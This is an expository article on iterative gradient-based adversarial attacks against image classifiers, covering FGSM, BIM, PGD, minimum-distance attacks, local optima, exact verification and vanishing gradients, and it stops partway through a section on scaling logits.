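# Local optima and dataset complexity in iterative gradient-based adversarial attacks

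## How an iterative attack searches for an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that is very close to a correctly classified image but that the classifier gets wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such inputs for deep neural networks in 2013, and researchers have since devised many procedures, called adversarial attacks, for producing them. Most standard attacks are iterative and gradient-based. They start at or near the image and change it in small steps, using the classifier's derivatives to choose each step.

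An iterative attack can fail for two reasons. There may be no adversarial example within the distance the attack is allowed to move, or the search may stop before reaching one, at a local optimum, which is a point that no small step improves. Success rates do not distinguish between these two failures, so a difference in success rates between two image datasets is hard to interpret.

### Loss, gradient and budget

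An image enters a classifier as a list of numbers x, one for each pixel of a greyscale image and three for each pixel of a colour image, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For every class i the network computes a score Z(x)ᵢ, the logit, and the class with the highest logit is its answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. To express how wrong an answer is, researchers mostly use the cross-entropy loss, which for an image of class y is

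L(x, y) = −log p(y | x).

The loss is close to zero when the network gives the correct class a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

Training holds the images fixed and changes the network's weights so as to lower the loss. An attack holds the weights fixed and changes the image so as to raise it. Backpropagation supplies the derivatives in both cases. The gradient that an attack needs, ∇ₓL, has one entry for each pixel value, and that entry is the rate at which the loss rises as the value increases. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the various attacks then in use as different ways of solving one constrained problem:

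maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

Here δ is the perturbation, ε is the perturbation budget, and the second condition keeps the result a valid image. The loss is a proxy for the attack's actual goal, which is to make the model answer wrongly. With ten classes, a loss below log 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a correct answer and a loss above log 10 (about 2.30) guarantees a wrong one, but between these values the answer can be either.

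The choice of norm ‖δ‖ determines which changes count as small. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, so an ℓ∞ budget of ε lets the attack alter every pixel at once, each by at most ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, so a large change to a few pixels can have the same ℓ2 norm as a slight change to all of them. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that no such distance matches human perception perfectly. Researchers set the budgets low enough that the true label should not change.

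### One step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest attack of this family, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

A classifier with three pixels and two classes shows why FGSM uses the sign of the gradient. Its weights are w = (2, −1, 0.5) and its bias is −0.55, and it chooses the correct class when the margin w·x − 0.55 is positive. For the image (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the margin is 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.55 = 0.2. The loss rises as the margin falls, so FGSM lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises the pixel with a negative weight. With ε = 0.1, the image becomes (0.4, 0.6, 0.4). Each pixel's change lowers the margin by 0.1 times the size of its weight, for a total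 of 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35. The new margin is −0.15, so the classifier chooses the wrong class.

No other perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget lowers the margin further, because each pixel affects the margin independently and has already moved as far as allowed in the direction that lowers it. The direction of each change matters, since only two of the eight ways to shift all three pixels by exactly 0.1 push the margin below zero. For any linear classifier, the greatest possible drop is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that this sum grows with the number of pixels while ε stays the same, so many imperceptible changes add up to a large one. They trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images after a single sign step of 0.25.

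### Several steps

One step is optimal for a linear model because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a neural network, the gradient varies with the input. Common networks consist of many linear pieces joined together, and the gradient at the image applies only to the piece containing the image.

To see the difficulty, suppose that the first pixel in the example above has weight 2 only while its value is above 0.45, and weight −2 below that, with no jump in the margin at 0.45. The gradient at the image is unchanged, so FGSM again moves to (0.4, 0.6, 0.4). But the first pixel now crosses 0.45 halfway through its move, and the second half undoes the first half's effect on the margin. The margin ends at 0.05 and the answer is still correct. Five steps of 0.02, with the gradient recomputed before each one, take the other two pixels to the same values, but the first pixel moves to 0.48, 0.46,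 0.44, 0.46 and then 0.44. The margin is then −0.03, so the iterative attack has found an adversarial example within the budget that the single step missed.

Real networks bend in this way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) shows that an image and its FGSM counterpart usually lie on different linear pieces, and that a path in the FGSM direction crosses markedly more boundaries between pieces than a path in a random direction. But the bending can be gentle overall. Carlini and Wagner found that the logit of the attacked class changes almost linearly between an image and a nearby adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9 across 1,000 test images from each of two datasets.

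The iterated version of FGSM goes by two names, the basic iterative method (BIM) and I-FGSM. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, defined it as

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Clip resets any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original image, or outside the valid range, to the nearest permitted value. They moved each pixel by 1 on the 0–255 scale at every step and took slightly more steps than a pixel needs to reach the edge of the budget, which for ε = 8 meant ten. On all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, against an undefended model (one that has had only ordinary training), FGSM roughly halved the accuracy even at the smallest budgets. BIM did more damage than FGSM at every budget below 48, and with finer perturbations.

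Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard iterative attack, differs from BIM mainly in where it begins. Mądry and colleagues start it at a random point inside the budget:

x₀ = x + u, with each entry of u drawn uniformly from [−ε, ε],
xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ).

The projection Π returns the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. Under an ℓ∞ budget, this is the same clipping as in BIM. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attack usually steps along the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and the projection shortens δ to length ε if it is longer. The method is conventionally called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss. Because the starting point is random, it is worth running the attack again on the same image, since each new start, called a restart, may lead to a different δ.

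### Searching for the shortest distance, and attacking from outside

FGSM, BIM and PGD all work within a fixed budget and either succeed or fail on each image. A second family of attacks looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. In the linear example, this can be calculated exactly, since the margin reaches zero at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.2/3.5 (about 0.057) or an ℓ2 distance of about 0.087.

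For networks, Carlini and Wagner choose a target class t and minimise a weighted sum,

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ),

in which f is zero or less exactly when the network assigns the image to t. The version of f that worked best in their tests is the amount by which the highest of the other logits exceeds Z(x + δ)ₜ, or zero if none does. To keep pixels valid without clipping, they write each one as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, and search over v instead. The constant c sets the exchange rate between closeness and success. On the handwritten digits of MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while with c above 1 it always succeeded but ended further from the image. They therefore ran a binary search over c for each image, with 20 values of c and 10,000 gradient steps for each, against the few dozen steps of a typical PGD run. When a minimum-distance attack gets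 stuck, the usual symptom is an adversarial example that lies further away than it needed to.

All of these methods need the gradient, so they assume a white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. An attacker without that access can make the adversarial example on a different model and hope that it transfers to the target. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), lists transfer among the main black-box techniques, alongside methods that query the target and observe its outputs. A failed transfer is weak evidence that the target is robust, since the search never used the target's gradient.

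### Three datasets

Nearly all the evidence on how these searches end comes from three collections of labelled images.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Numbers per image | Classes | Customary ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28 × 28, greyscale | 784 | 10 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs of animals and vehicles | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 8/255 (about 0.031) |
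| ImageNet | photographs of objects and animals | varies; often 224 × 224 or 299 × 299, colour | 150,528 or 268,203 | 1,000 | 4/255 (about 0.016) |

The MNIST budget is almost ten times that of CIFAR-10 and nineteen times that of ImageNet, which makes direct comparison difficult. The rationale for the larger budget is that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, and Goodfellow and colleagues noted that people can easily read the digits after changes of about that size. The budget still has a limit, because Mądry and colleagues remark that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey. The budgets for the other two datasets come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (*RobustBench*, 2020) set up to test defended classifiers under identical conditions. RobustBench also has an ℓ2 track for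 CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5. The two tracks set quite different tasks, because an ℓ∞ perturbation that uses its whole 8/255 on every pixel has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74.

### Adversarial training and the scores

Adversarial training, the defence that dominates the leaderboard, trains the classifier on adversarial examples made afresh throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to clean images and their FGSM versions, which cut a network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues described adversarial training as a nested problem of finding the weights that minimise the average, over the training images, of the highest loss an attacker can reach within the budget. The attack used in training has to find that highest loss, and if it searches poorly, the defence will be poor. When they trained networks on FGSM examples at large budgets,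 the networks learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD. The group trained with PGD instead, using 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

Two measures describe the outcome of an attack. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. RobustBench computes it over all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a fixed set of 5,000 ImageNet images, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Attack success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack finds an adversarial example, so it depends on which images are counted. The top CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard, whose newest entries date from 2024, classifies 93.68% of images correctly without an attack and 73.71% under attack. The attack therefore succeeded on 21.3% of the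 images that the model originally classified correctly, or 20.0% of all test images. The rate is 26.3% if images that the model misclassified before the attack also count as successes.

An undefended model on the same leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, estimated this loss by comparing defended models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. The 98 defended models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy, and their clean accuracy is 7.6 points below that of their ordinary counterparts. The 30 defended ImageNet models average 73.12% clean and 46.69% robust accuracy, with a clean-accuracy gap of 8.5 points.

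All these robust accuracies are upper bounds. Anyone can confirm an adversarial example by running the classifier on it, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy. With the budget fixed at 8/255 and only the search varying, its accuracy was 86.0% against examples transferred from a copy of the network with ordinary training, 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps.

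To tighten the bound, RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks in which each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. AutoAttack can still miss adversarial examples. One model on the RobustBench leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a PGD variant with an approximated gradient lowered it to 73.10%. Computing the true robust accuracy is infeasible for networks of this size, and Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for a single-layer network. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that certain images have no adversarial example within the budget, but this bound is often far too low. The two bounds are rarely close, but one small CIFAR-10 network has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack score of 32.64%, so it is unknown whether an adversarial example exists for about 0.4%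 of the test images. That network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

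## What a local optimum is and how good those found by attacks are

The permitted perturbation with the highest loss is the global maximum. A local maximum is a permitted perturbation δ* whose loss is at least as high as that of every other permitted perturbation close to it. In symbols, there is some radius r > 0 such that

L(x + δ) ≤ L(x + δ*) for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and ‖δ − δ*‖∞ ≤ r.

The global maximum also meets this definition, but the loss of a network can have many other local maxima that are lower.

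Under an ℓ∞ budget, each pixel can change by any amount from −ε to ε, so the permitted perturbations form a box. Strictly inside the box, a smooth loss can have a local maximum only where its gradient is zero. On the boundary, the gradient at a local maximum need not be zero. If a pixel at +ε has a positive derivative, increasing it further would raise the loss but exceed the budget. So at a local maximum of a smooth loss, each pixel either has a derivative of zero or is at the end of its interval towards which its derivative points. In the FGSM result on the linear classifier above, for example, all three pixels are at the ends of their intervals and the gradient is not zero, yet no permitted perturbation has a higher loss.

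### Measuring how complete the climb is

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, turned this condition into a number that an attack can compute for each image. Write g for the gradient at the current perturbation δ. If the loss were linear, moving from δ to another perturbation δ′ would raise it by ⟨δ′ − δ, g⟩, which is each pixel's change times its derivative, summed over all pixels. The measure, which they call the first-order stationary condition, is the largest such rise that the budget allows. The best δ′ puts every pixel at the end of its interval that its derivative favours, so ⟨δ′, g⟩ equals ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, and the measure is

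c(δ) = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨δ, g⟩.

If ε = 0.1, g = (2, −1, 0.5) and δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0), the first term is 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35 and the second is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.3, so c = 0.05. The first two pixels contribute nothing because they have already moved as far as ε allows in the directions given by the signs of their derivatives. The whole 0.05 comes from the third pixel, which could still move by 0.1 at a slope of 0.5.

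Each pixel contributes zero or more to c, so c is zero only when every pixel meets the condition for a local maximum. A zero c doesn't guarantee a local maximum, because the gradient is also zero at a minimum, at a saddle point and on a flat stretch of the loss. The formula also doesn't account for the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. A blank MNIST pixel is already at 0 and cannot go lower, so if its derivative is negative, c includes a rise in loss that the attack cannot achieve. Replacing −ε and ε with each pixel's true limits corrects this.

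Wang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with ten steps of PGD and sorted the results into 20 groups by their value of c, from 0 to 0.1. Across the groups, the network's accuracy fell and the average loss rose roughly linearly as c approached zero. When they followed 20 random images step by step, c fell consistently towards zero, but the loss levelled off at widely different values. The value of c therefore indicates how close an attack is to converging, but not whether a higher maximum exists elsewhere in the box.

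### When a local maximum traps the attack

An image with a single pixel is enough to show the difference. Let the budget be ε = 1 in arbitrary units, and let the loss be the amount by which the best wrong class outscores the correct one, so that a positive loss means a misclassified image. The loss runs in straight lines between these points:

| Perturbation δ | −1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
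| Loss | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

At δ = 0, the unperturbed image, the loss is about −0.43 and rises to the right. An attack that takes small steps from there climbs to 0.4 and stays near it, because the loss falls on both sides. The loss at 0.4 is −0.1, so the attack fails. Every perturbation below about −0.73, including −1, gives an adversarial example. To reach these from 0, the attack would have to go down into the valley at −0.2, but the gradient never points that way. FGSM also fails, because it jumps to 1, where the loss is −0.5.

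This attack is trapped, meaning that it ends at a local maximum that is not adversarial although an adversarial example exists within the budget. Two small changes to the example show why both conditions matter. If the whole curve were 0.2 higher, the attack would still end near 0.4 and miss the higher maximum at −1, but the loss at 0.4 would be 0.1 and the attack would succeed. If the curve stayed as it is and the budget shrank to 0.7, the attack would take the same steps and fail, so the run would look identical to the trapped one, but the image would be robust because no adversarial example would exist within the budget.

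The example also shows a weakness in c. At −1 the slope is −1.125 and c is zero, as it should be at a maximum on the boundary. The maximum at 0.4, however, is a kink where the slope jumps from 0.83 to −0.67. c is 0.5 just to its left and 0.93 just to its right, so c never approaches zero if an attack keeps stepping back and forth across the peak. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) proves a related result for the one-pixel case: if PGD has taken enough steps to cross the budget and c is still positive, the steps cannot all have gone in the same direction. Kinks are common because most image classifiers use ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z and so bend at z = 0. A large c can therefore mean either that the attack stopped too early or that it is stepping back and forth across a kink.

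### Whether gradient steps reach a local maximum at all

Nothing in the definition of PGD guarantees that it will arrive at a local maximum. It could stall at a saddle point or take impractically long. Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, proved that it does arrive, and reasonably fast, under the following assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer of m units with a smooth activation function (softplus), and its weights are random, as they are before training.
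- The hidden layer is very wide, with m at least of the order of d^(5/2) for an input of d numbers.
- The budget is an ℓ2 ball whose radius ε is at most of the order of 1/(log m)².
- The attack starts at a random point in the ball and steps along the gradient itself, with a step size η below both ε² and a bound of the order of 1/(log m)².
- The loss is the squared error, and the network's output stays at least a fixed distance from the correct value everywhere in the ball.

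With high probability, PGD then takes O(1/η²) steps to reach a point on the surface of the ball within O(√η) of a local maximum. If the step size shrinks suitably after that, the attack converges to the maximum itself.

In the proof, the gradient never vanishes inside the ball, so every step that stays inside raises the loss by at least an amount proportional to η. On the surface, the attack could stop only where the gradient is perpendicular to the surface. Deng and colleagues show that each of these points is a true maximum or minimum, never a saddle point. A random start keeps the attack away from the minima, and once the attack comes close to a maximum, it stays there.

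These conditions are far from those of an ordinary attack. For an MNIST image, d^(5/2) is about 17 million hidden units, up to an unspecified constant factor. The theorem also does not cover sign steps, the ℓ∞ box or trained weights. Deng and colleagues do argue that it extends to other losses, including cross-entropy, as long as the loss keeps changing with the network's output.

The theorem's main limitation is that it guarantees only a local maximum. The trapped attack in the one-pixel example also ends at a local maximum, so this kind of guarantee doesn't rule out that failure. Deng and colleagues have a stronger result for very small budgets. Below some threshold for ε, the gradient points in nearly the same direction throughout the ball, the surface has only one local maximum, and PGD reaches the global maximum. For larger budgets, their two-dimensional simulations show surfaces with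 many separate optima.

Training appears to make the search harder. In an experiment with a convolutional network on MNIST, Deng and colleagues started the attack at low points of the loss and measured how quickly the attack climbed away from them. The climb was significantly slower after many epochs (passes through the training data) of adversarial training than at the beginning. Wang and colleagues saw a similar trend on CIFAR-10, where PGD examples had much lower c at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. The theorem therefore applies to the stage of training when the search is easiest.

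### The argument that PGD finds maxima as good as any

Mądry and colleagues argue that local maxima have roughly the same loss in practice, so it hardly matters which one an attack reaches. They conclude that PGD is a "universal" attack among first-order methods, meaning those that use only the loss and its gradient.

Their argument rests on experiments with MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, some trained normally and some adversarially. They ran PGD repeatedly on the same image from random points in the box. In sets of 20 runs, the loss rose similarly each time and levelled off after a few steps. They then took five images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each one. For each image and network, the final losses formed a narrow cluster without extreme outliers.

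The group also compared the end points, because this result would mean little if all the runs had ended at the same one. The distances between end points were close to those between random points in the box, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The runs had therefore found distinct maxima, spread widely through the box, with nearly equal loss.

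Mądry and colleagues conjecture from these observations that other first-order attacks will not find significantly better maxima than PGD. As further support, they report that networks trained to withstand PGD also withstand a range of other attacks. For instance, the adversarially trained MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy against their strongest PGD attack and 94.0% against PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss function.

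The conjecture concerns the maxima that attackers can find, and the group says explicitly that isolated maxima with much higher losses may exist. They compare this to cryptography, where a cipher counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it, even though the key exists. On this view, a network that resists PGD is safe in practice, though it may still have adversarial examples.

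Sampling cannot settle whether better maxima exist. If a random start had a 3 in 100,000 chance of leading to one, 100,000 starts would still miss it about 5% of the time, and the chance could plausibly be far smaller in a space with 784 dimensions. Suppose a run finds the better maximum only if 20 particular pixels all start in the upper half of their intervals. About one random start in a million would meet this condition, even though the region covers half the range of each of those 20 pixels and the full range of the other 764.

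A second difficulty is that one local maximum can be adversarial when another with only slightly lower loss is not. The group's own MNIST network still classified 91.8% of test images correctly after one run of 100 PGD steps, but 89.3% after 20 such runs, so the restarts found adversarial examples for another 2.5% of the images.

### Comparing attacks with the true minimum

A direct test needs the true optimum, which exact solvers can compute for small networks. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex, a solver that takes an image and a distance and either returns an adversarial example within that distance or proves that there is none. They started with an adversarial example from the Carlini and Wagner attack, then ran a binary search with Reluplex to find the minimum distance to within 0.001.

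Their MNIST network had three hidden layers of 24 units and about 20,000 weights, and it classified 97% of images correctly. They also made an adversarially trained version. They ran 90 searches on each network, using ten images and nine wrong target classes per image. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the solver finished 38 searches on the ordinary network and 81 on the adversarially trained one. In the finished searches, the attack's examples were on average within about 12% of the minimum distance for both networks. On the ordinary network, the mean distance was 0.042 for the attack and 0.038 for the exact solution. On the adversarially trained network, the means were 0.211 and 0.193.

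Some errors were much larger than the averages. In many cases the closest adversarial example was 30% or 40% nearer than the one the attack had found, and for an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network the improvement ranged from 21% to 47% across target classes. Carlini and colleagues traced the worst cases to the start of the search, where the gradient led away from the closest example and towards a worse local minimum of distance. Gradient descent converged to the known optimum when they first moved the image slightly towards it, but slight moves in random directions did not help much.

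This is the one-pixel trap in a real network. A path to the better solution exists, but neither the gradient at the image nor a little random noise leads to it. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless read their results as support for the universality conjecture, and the attack did come close on average. Their evidence is compatible with the careful form of the conjecture, since an exact solver, not another first-order attack, found the better examples. But it contradicts the stronger claim that no much better examples exist.

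The finished searches may not be typical. On the ordinary network, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 in those searches but 0.063 across all 90, so the solver tended to finish when an adversarial example was nearby. The size of the error on the harder cases is unknown.

The exact distances also show that adversarial training moved the nearest adversarial examples further away, rather than just making them harder to find. On the 35 searches that finished for both networks, the mean minimum distance was 0.039 for the ordinary network and 0.165 for the adversarially trained one, 4.2 times as far. The attack's relative error was about the same on both. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the minimum distance was smaller after adversarial training, by 12.8% on average.

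Other comparisons show the same pattern of small average errors with a long tail. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, computed the exact ℓ2 minimum for 50 MNIST images on two small networks, one with a single hidden layer of 50 units and one with hidden layers of 50 and 15. They divided each attack's distance by the exact minimum:

| Attack | One hidden layer: mean (worst) | Two hidden layers: mean (worst) |
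|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.03 (1.45) | 1.07 (1.45) |
| DeepFool, a fast minimum-distance attack | 1.12 (1.61) | 1.14 (1.60) |
| L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser | 1.27 (2.29) | 1.02 (1.35) |
| Croce and Hein's search | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) |

Even in the two best pairings of a gradient attack with a network, the attack came close to the minimum on only about 70% of the images. The gap was significant on the rest, and large on a few of them.

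Croce and Hein's own method found the minimum every time. A ReLU network is linear within each of its pieces, so the method can easily find the exact closest adversarial example inside any one piece. It starts from DeepFool's answer, picks random points around the best adversarial examples found so far, and searches the piece containing each point, for at most 1,531 pieces per image. Randomness was evidently more useful here than in Carlini and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that Croce and Hein searched around several adversarial examples over a wide radius, whereas Carlini and colleagues only slightly perturbed the original image before following the gradient. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different norms and networks.

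Marro and Lombardi (2023) made the largest comparison of attacks with exact distances in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*. They used more than 2,200 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and trained three small architectures per dataset in three ways. For every image, they kept the closest adversarial example found by a pool of seven methods, including BIM, PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack. The mean ℓ∞ distance to these examples exceeded the exact minimum by 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. The error was predictable, since a straight line fitted to the attack and exact distances explained over 99% of the variance on both datasets.

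A pool of attacks has an advantage over any single attack because one method can escape a local optimum where another gets stuck. The networks were also weak classifiers. None had more than about 80,000 parameters, and those with ordinary training classified at most 55.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Marro and Lombardi left out the 12% of MNIST images and 16% of CIFAR-10 images for which the solver could not prove its answer optimal.

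Small errors in distance can still distort a score at a fixed budget. An attack that overshoots every minimum distance by 12% will make an image look robust at ε = 0.3 if the image's closest adversarial example lies between about 0.268 and 0.3. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) used an exact solver to find the MNIST test images that had an adversarial example within the budget, grouped them by minimum distance, and ran PGD once on each from a random start. PGD almost always succeeded when the minimum distance was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as that distance approached ε. A network could therefore look robust under PGD simply because many of its closest adversarial examples lie just inside the budget.

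### Why exact search is so hard

Exact solvers struggle with networks of even a few hundred units, and there is a theoretical reason for this. Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given ℓ∞ distance of an image is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time polynomial in the size of the problem. NP-complete problems are among the hardest in NP, because a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

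The problem is in NP because checking a proposed adversarial example is quick. To show that it is among the hardest problems in NP, Marro and Lombardi translate 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, into an attack. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three terms, such as "A or B or not C".

The translation uses an image with one pixel for each variable. Every pixel starts at ½ and the budget is also ½, so the attack may set each pixel to anything from 0 to 1. A value above ½ stands for true and any other value for false. The network first converts each pixel to exactly 0 or 1 and then evaluates the clauses, since ReLU units can carry out the logic:

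not a = 1 − a,
a or b or c = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c).

The second expression equals 1 if any of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The network assigns the image to class 1 if every clause is true and to class 0 otherwise. The starting image is always in class 0, so an adversarial example is the same thing as a solution to the 3-SAT problem.

Therefore, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution, any fast attack will miss an adversarial example that exists on some ReLU networks, whatever step rule or starting point it uses.

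*Reluplex* (2017), the paper that introduced the solver, gave a proof for a more general question, whether any input in a given region leads to an output in a given region. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found two flaws in the proof and repaired both. First, a part of the construction meant to force each input to lie close to 0 or 1 in fact accepted every value in between. Second, the proof did not show that a solution can always be written in a reasonable number of digits.

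Their repair also shows that the hard part is choosing which ReLU units are active (have an input of zero or more). Once that pattern is fixed, the network is linear and the remaining problem is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But each additional unit doubles the number of possible patterns, and the 72 hidden units of the network that Carlini and colleagues studied allow about 4.7 × 10²¹ of them. Solvers can rule out most patterns without examining them individually, but not always enough to finish in time, which is why so many of the searches timed out.

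NP-completeness describes the worst case. The proofs use artificial networks, and the theorem doesn't imply that a network trained on photographs is as hard to search. Even so, Marro and Lombardi's experiments on their small networks took about 45,000 hours of processor time.

### Judging attacks on larger networks

For networks of realistic size, computing the exact minimum distance to an adversarial example is infeasible, and certified lower bounds are too loose to substitute for it. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) tested methods that replace each ReLU with a simpler convex approximation, using ten MNIST images and networks with ordinary or adversarial training. The distances these methods certified were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than those PGD found. The true minimum lies between the two, but the gap is too wide to tell whether PGD's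 distances were 10% or 100% above it. Even the most computationally demanding of these methods did not close the gap.

Researchers therefore compare attacks with each other. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ran a large pool of minimum-distance attacks and recorded the shortest distance that any of them found for each image. They then plotted robust accuracy against the perturbation budget and scored each attack by how closely its curve followed the curve for the whole pool. The best possible score is 1. They used these scores to assemble small groups of complementary attacks, which they tested on 13 defended CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models that they had not used to select the attacks. The groups matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the models under the ℓ2 norm and on up to 10 under the ℓ∞ norm. An attack with a score of 1 can still be far from the true minimum,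 because a local optimum that traps every attack in the pool doesn't affect the score.

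## Failures that look like local optima

When PGD ends with the model still giving the correct answer, the attack may be trapped in a local optimum, but four other failures produce the same result. Rounding may have turned the gradient into zeros. The model may mask its gradients, so following them does not lead to the adversarial examples that exist. The attack loss may have risen without bringing the image closer to a wrong answer. Or the run may have been too short. Each failure has its own remedy, and a researcher who overlooks them may wrongly conclude that the model is robust.

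### Gradients that vanish

Write zᵢ for the logit of class i, pᵢ for its probability and y for the correct class. Substituting the softmax into the cross-entropy loss gives

L = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to zᵢ is exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is pᵢ. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ, with the sum over the wrong classes.

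The probabilities add up to 1, so 1 − p_y is the total probability of the wrong classes, and the gradient simplifies to

∇ₓL = Σ pᵢ ∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_y), again over the wrong classes.

In the cross-entropy gradient, each wrong class contributes the direction that raises its logit relative to the correct class's logit, weighted by the wrong class's probability. These weights sum to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class, so the gradient shrinks to zero as p_y approaches 1, however strongly the logits respond to the pixels.

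This matters to a sign step only because computers round very small numbers to zero, and a sign step does not move a pixel whose derivative is zero. In exact arithmetic, derivatives of 10⁻³⁰ and 1 would produce the same step because they have the same sign. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) shows the problem in an undefended two-class network that decides whether a voter has filled in a bubble. For one marked bubble, the logits were 49.2 and −48.6, so the wrong class had a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. That is below 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest number that the usual 32-bit format holds at full precision. The computed probability was zero, and so was the whole gradient. A similar-looking mark had logits of 18.5 and −18.1 and a wrong-class probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is large enough for a sign step.

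When the same architecture was trained only on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, the first PGD step had a zero gradient on all 1,000 test images. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, left this network at 100% accuracy even with a budget of 255/255, which allows the attack to turn any image into any other. When the researchers replaced cross-entropy with a loss based directly on the logits, accuracy fell to 50% at 64/255 and to zero at 255/255. When the training data also included ambiguous marks, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 16.8% with a budget of 4/255 but at 64.7% with 16/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, since every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 16/255. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends checking that an attack's success never falls as the budget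 grows and that an attack with no limit always succeeds.

Targeted attacks avoid the problem at the start of the search. They raise log pₜ for a chosen wrong class t, and the gradient of log pₜ is the sum of pᵢ ∇ₓ(zₜ − zᵢ) over the other classes. If the model is confident in the correct class, the term for that class has a weight close to 1. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) shows that this gradient vanishes only once the model is confident in the target class, by which time the attack has succeeded.

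### Dividing the logits by a constant

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the classifier makes the same decision on every image and has the same adversarial examples. Any change in an attack's success must therefore come from the attack.

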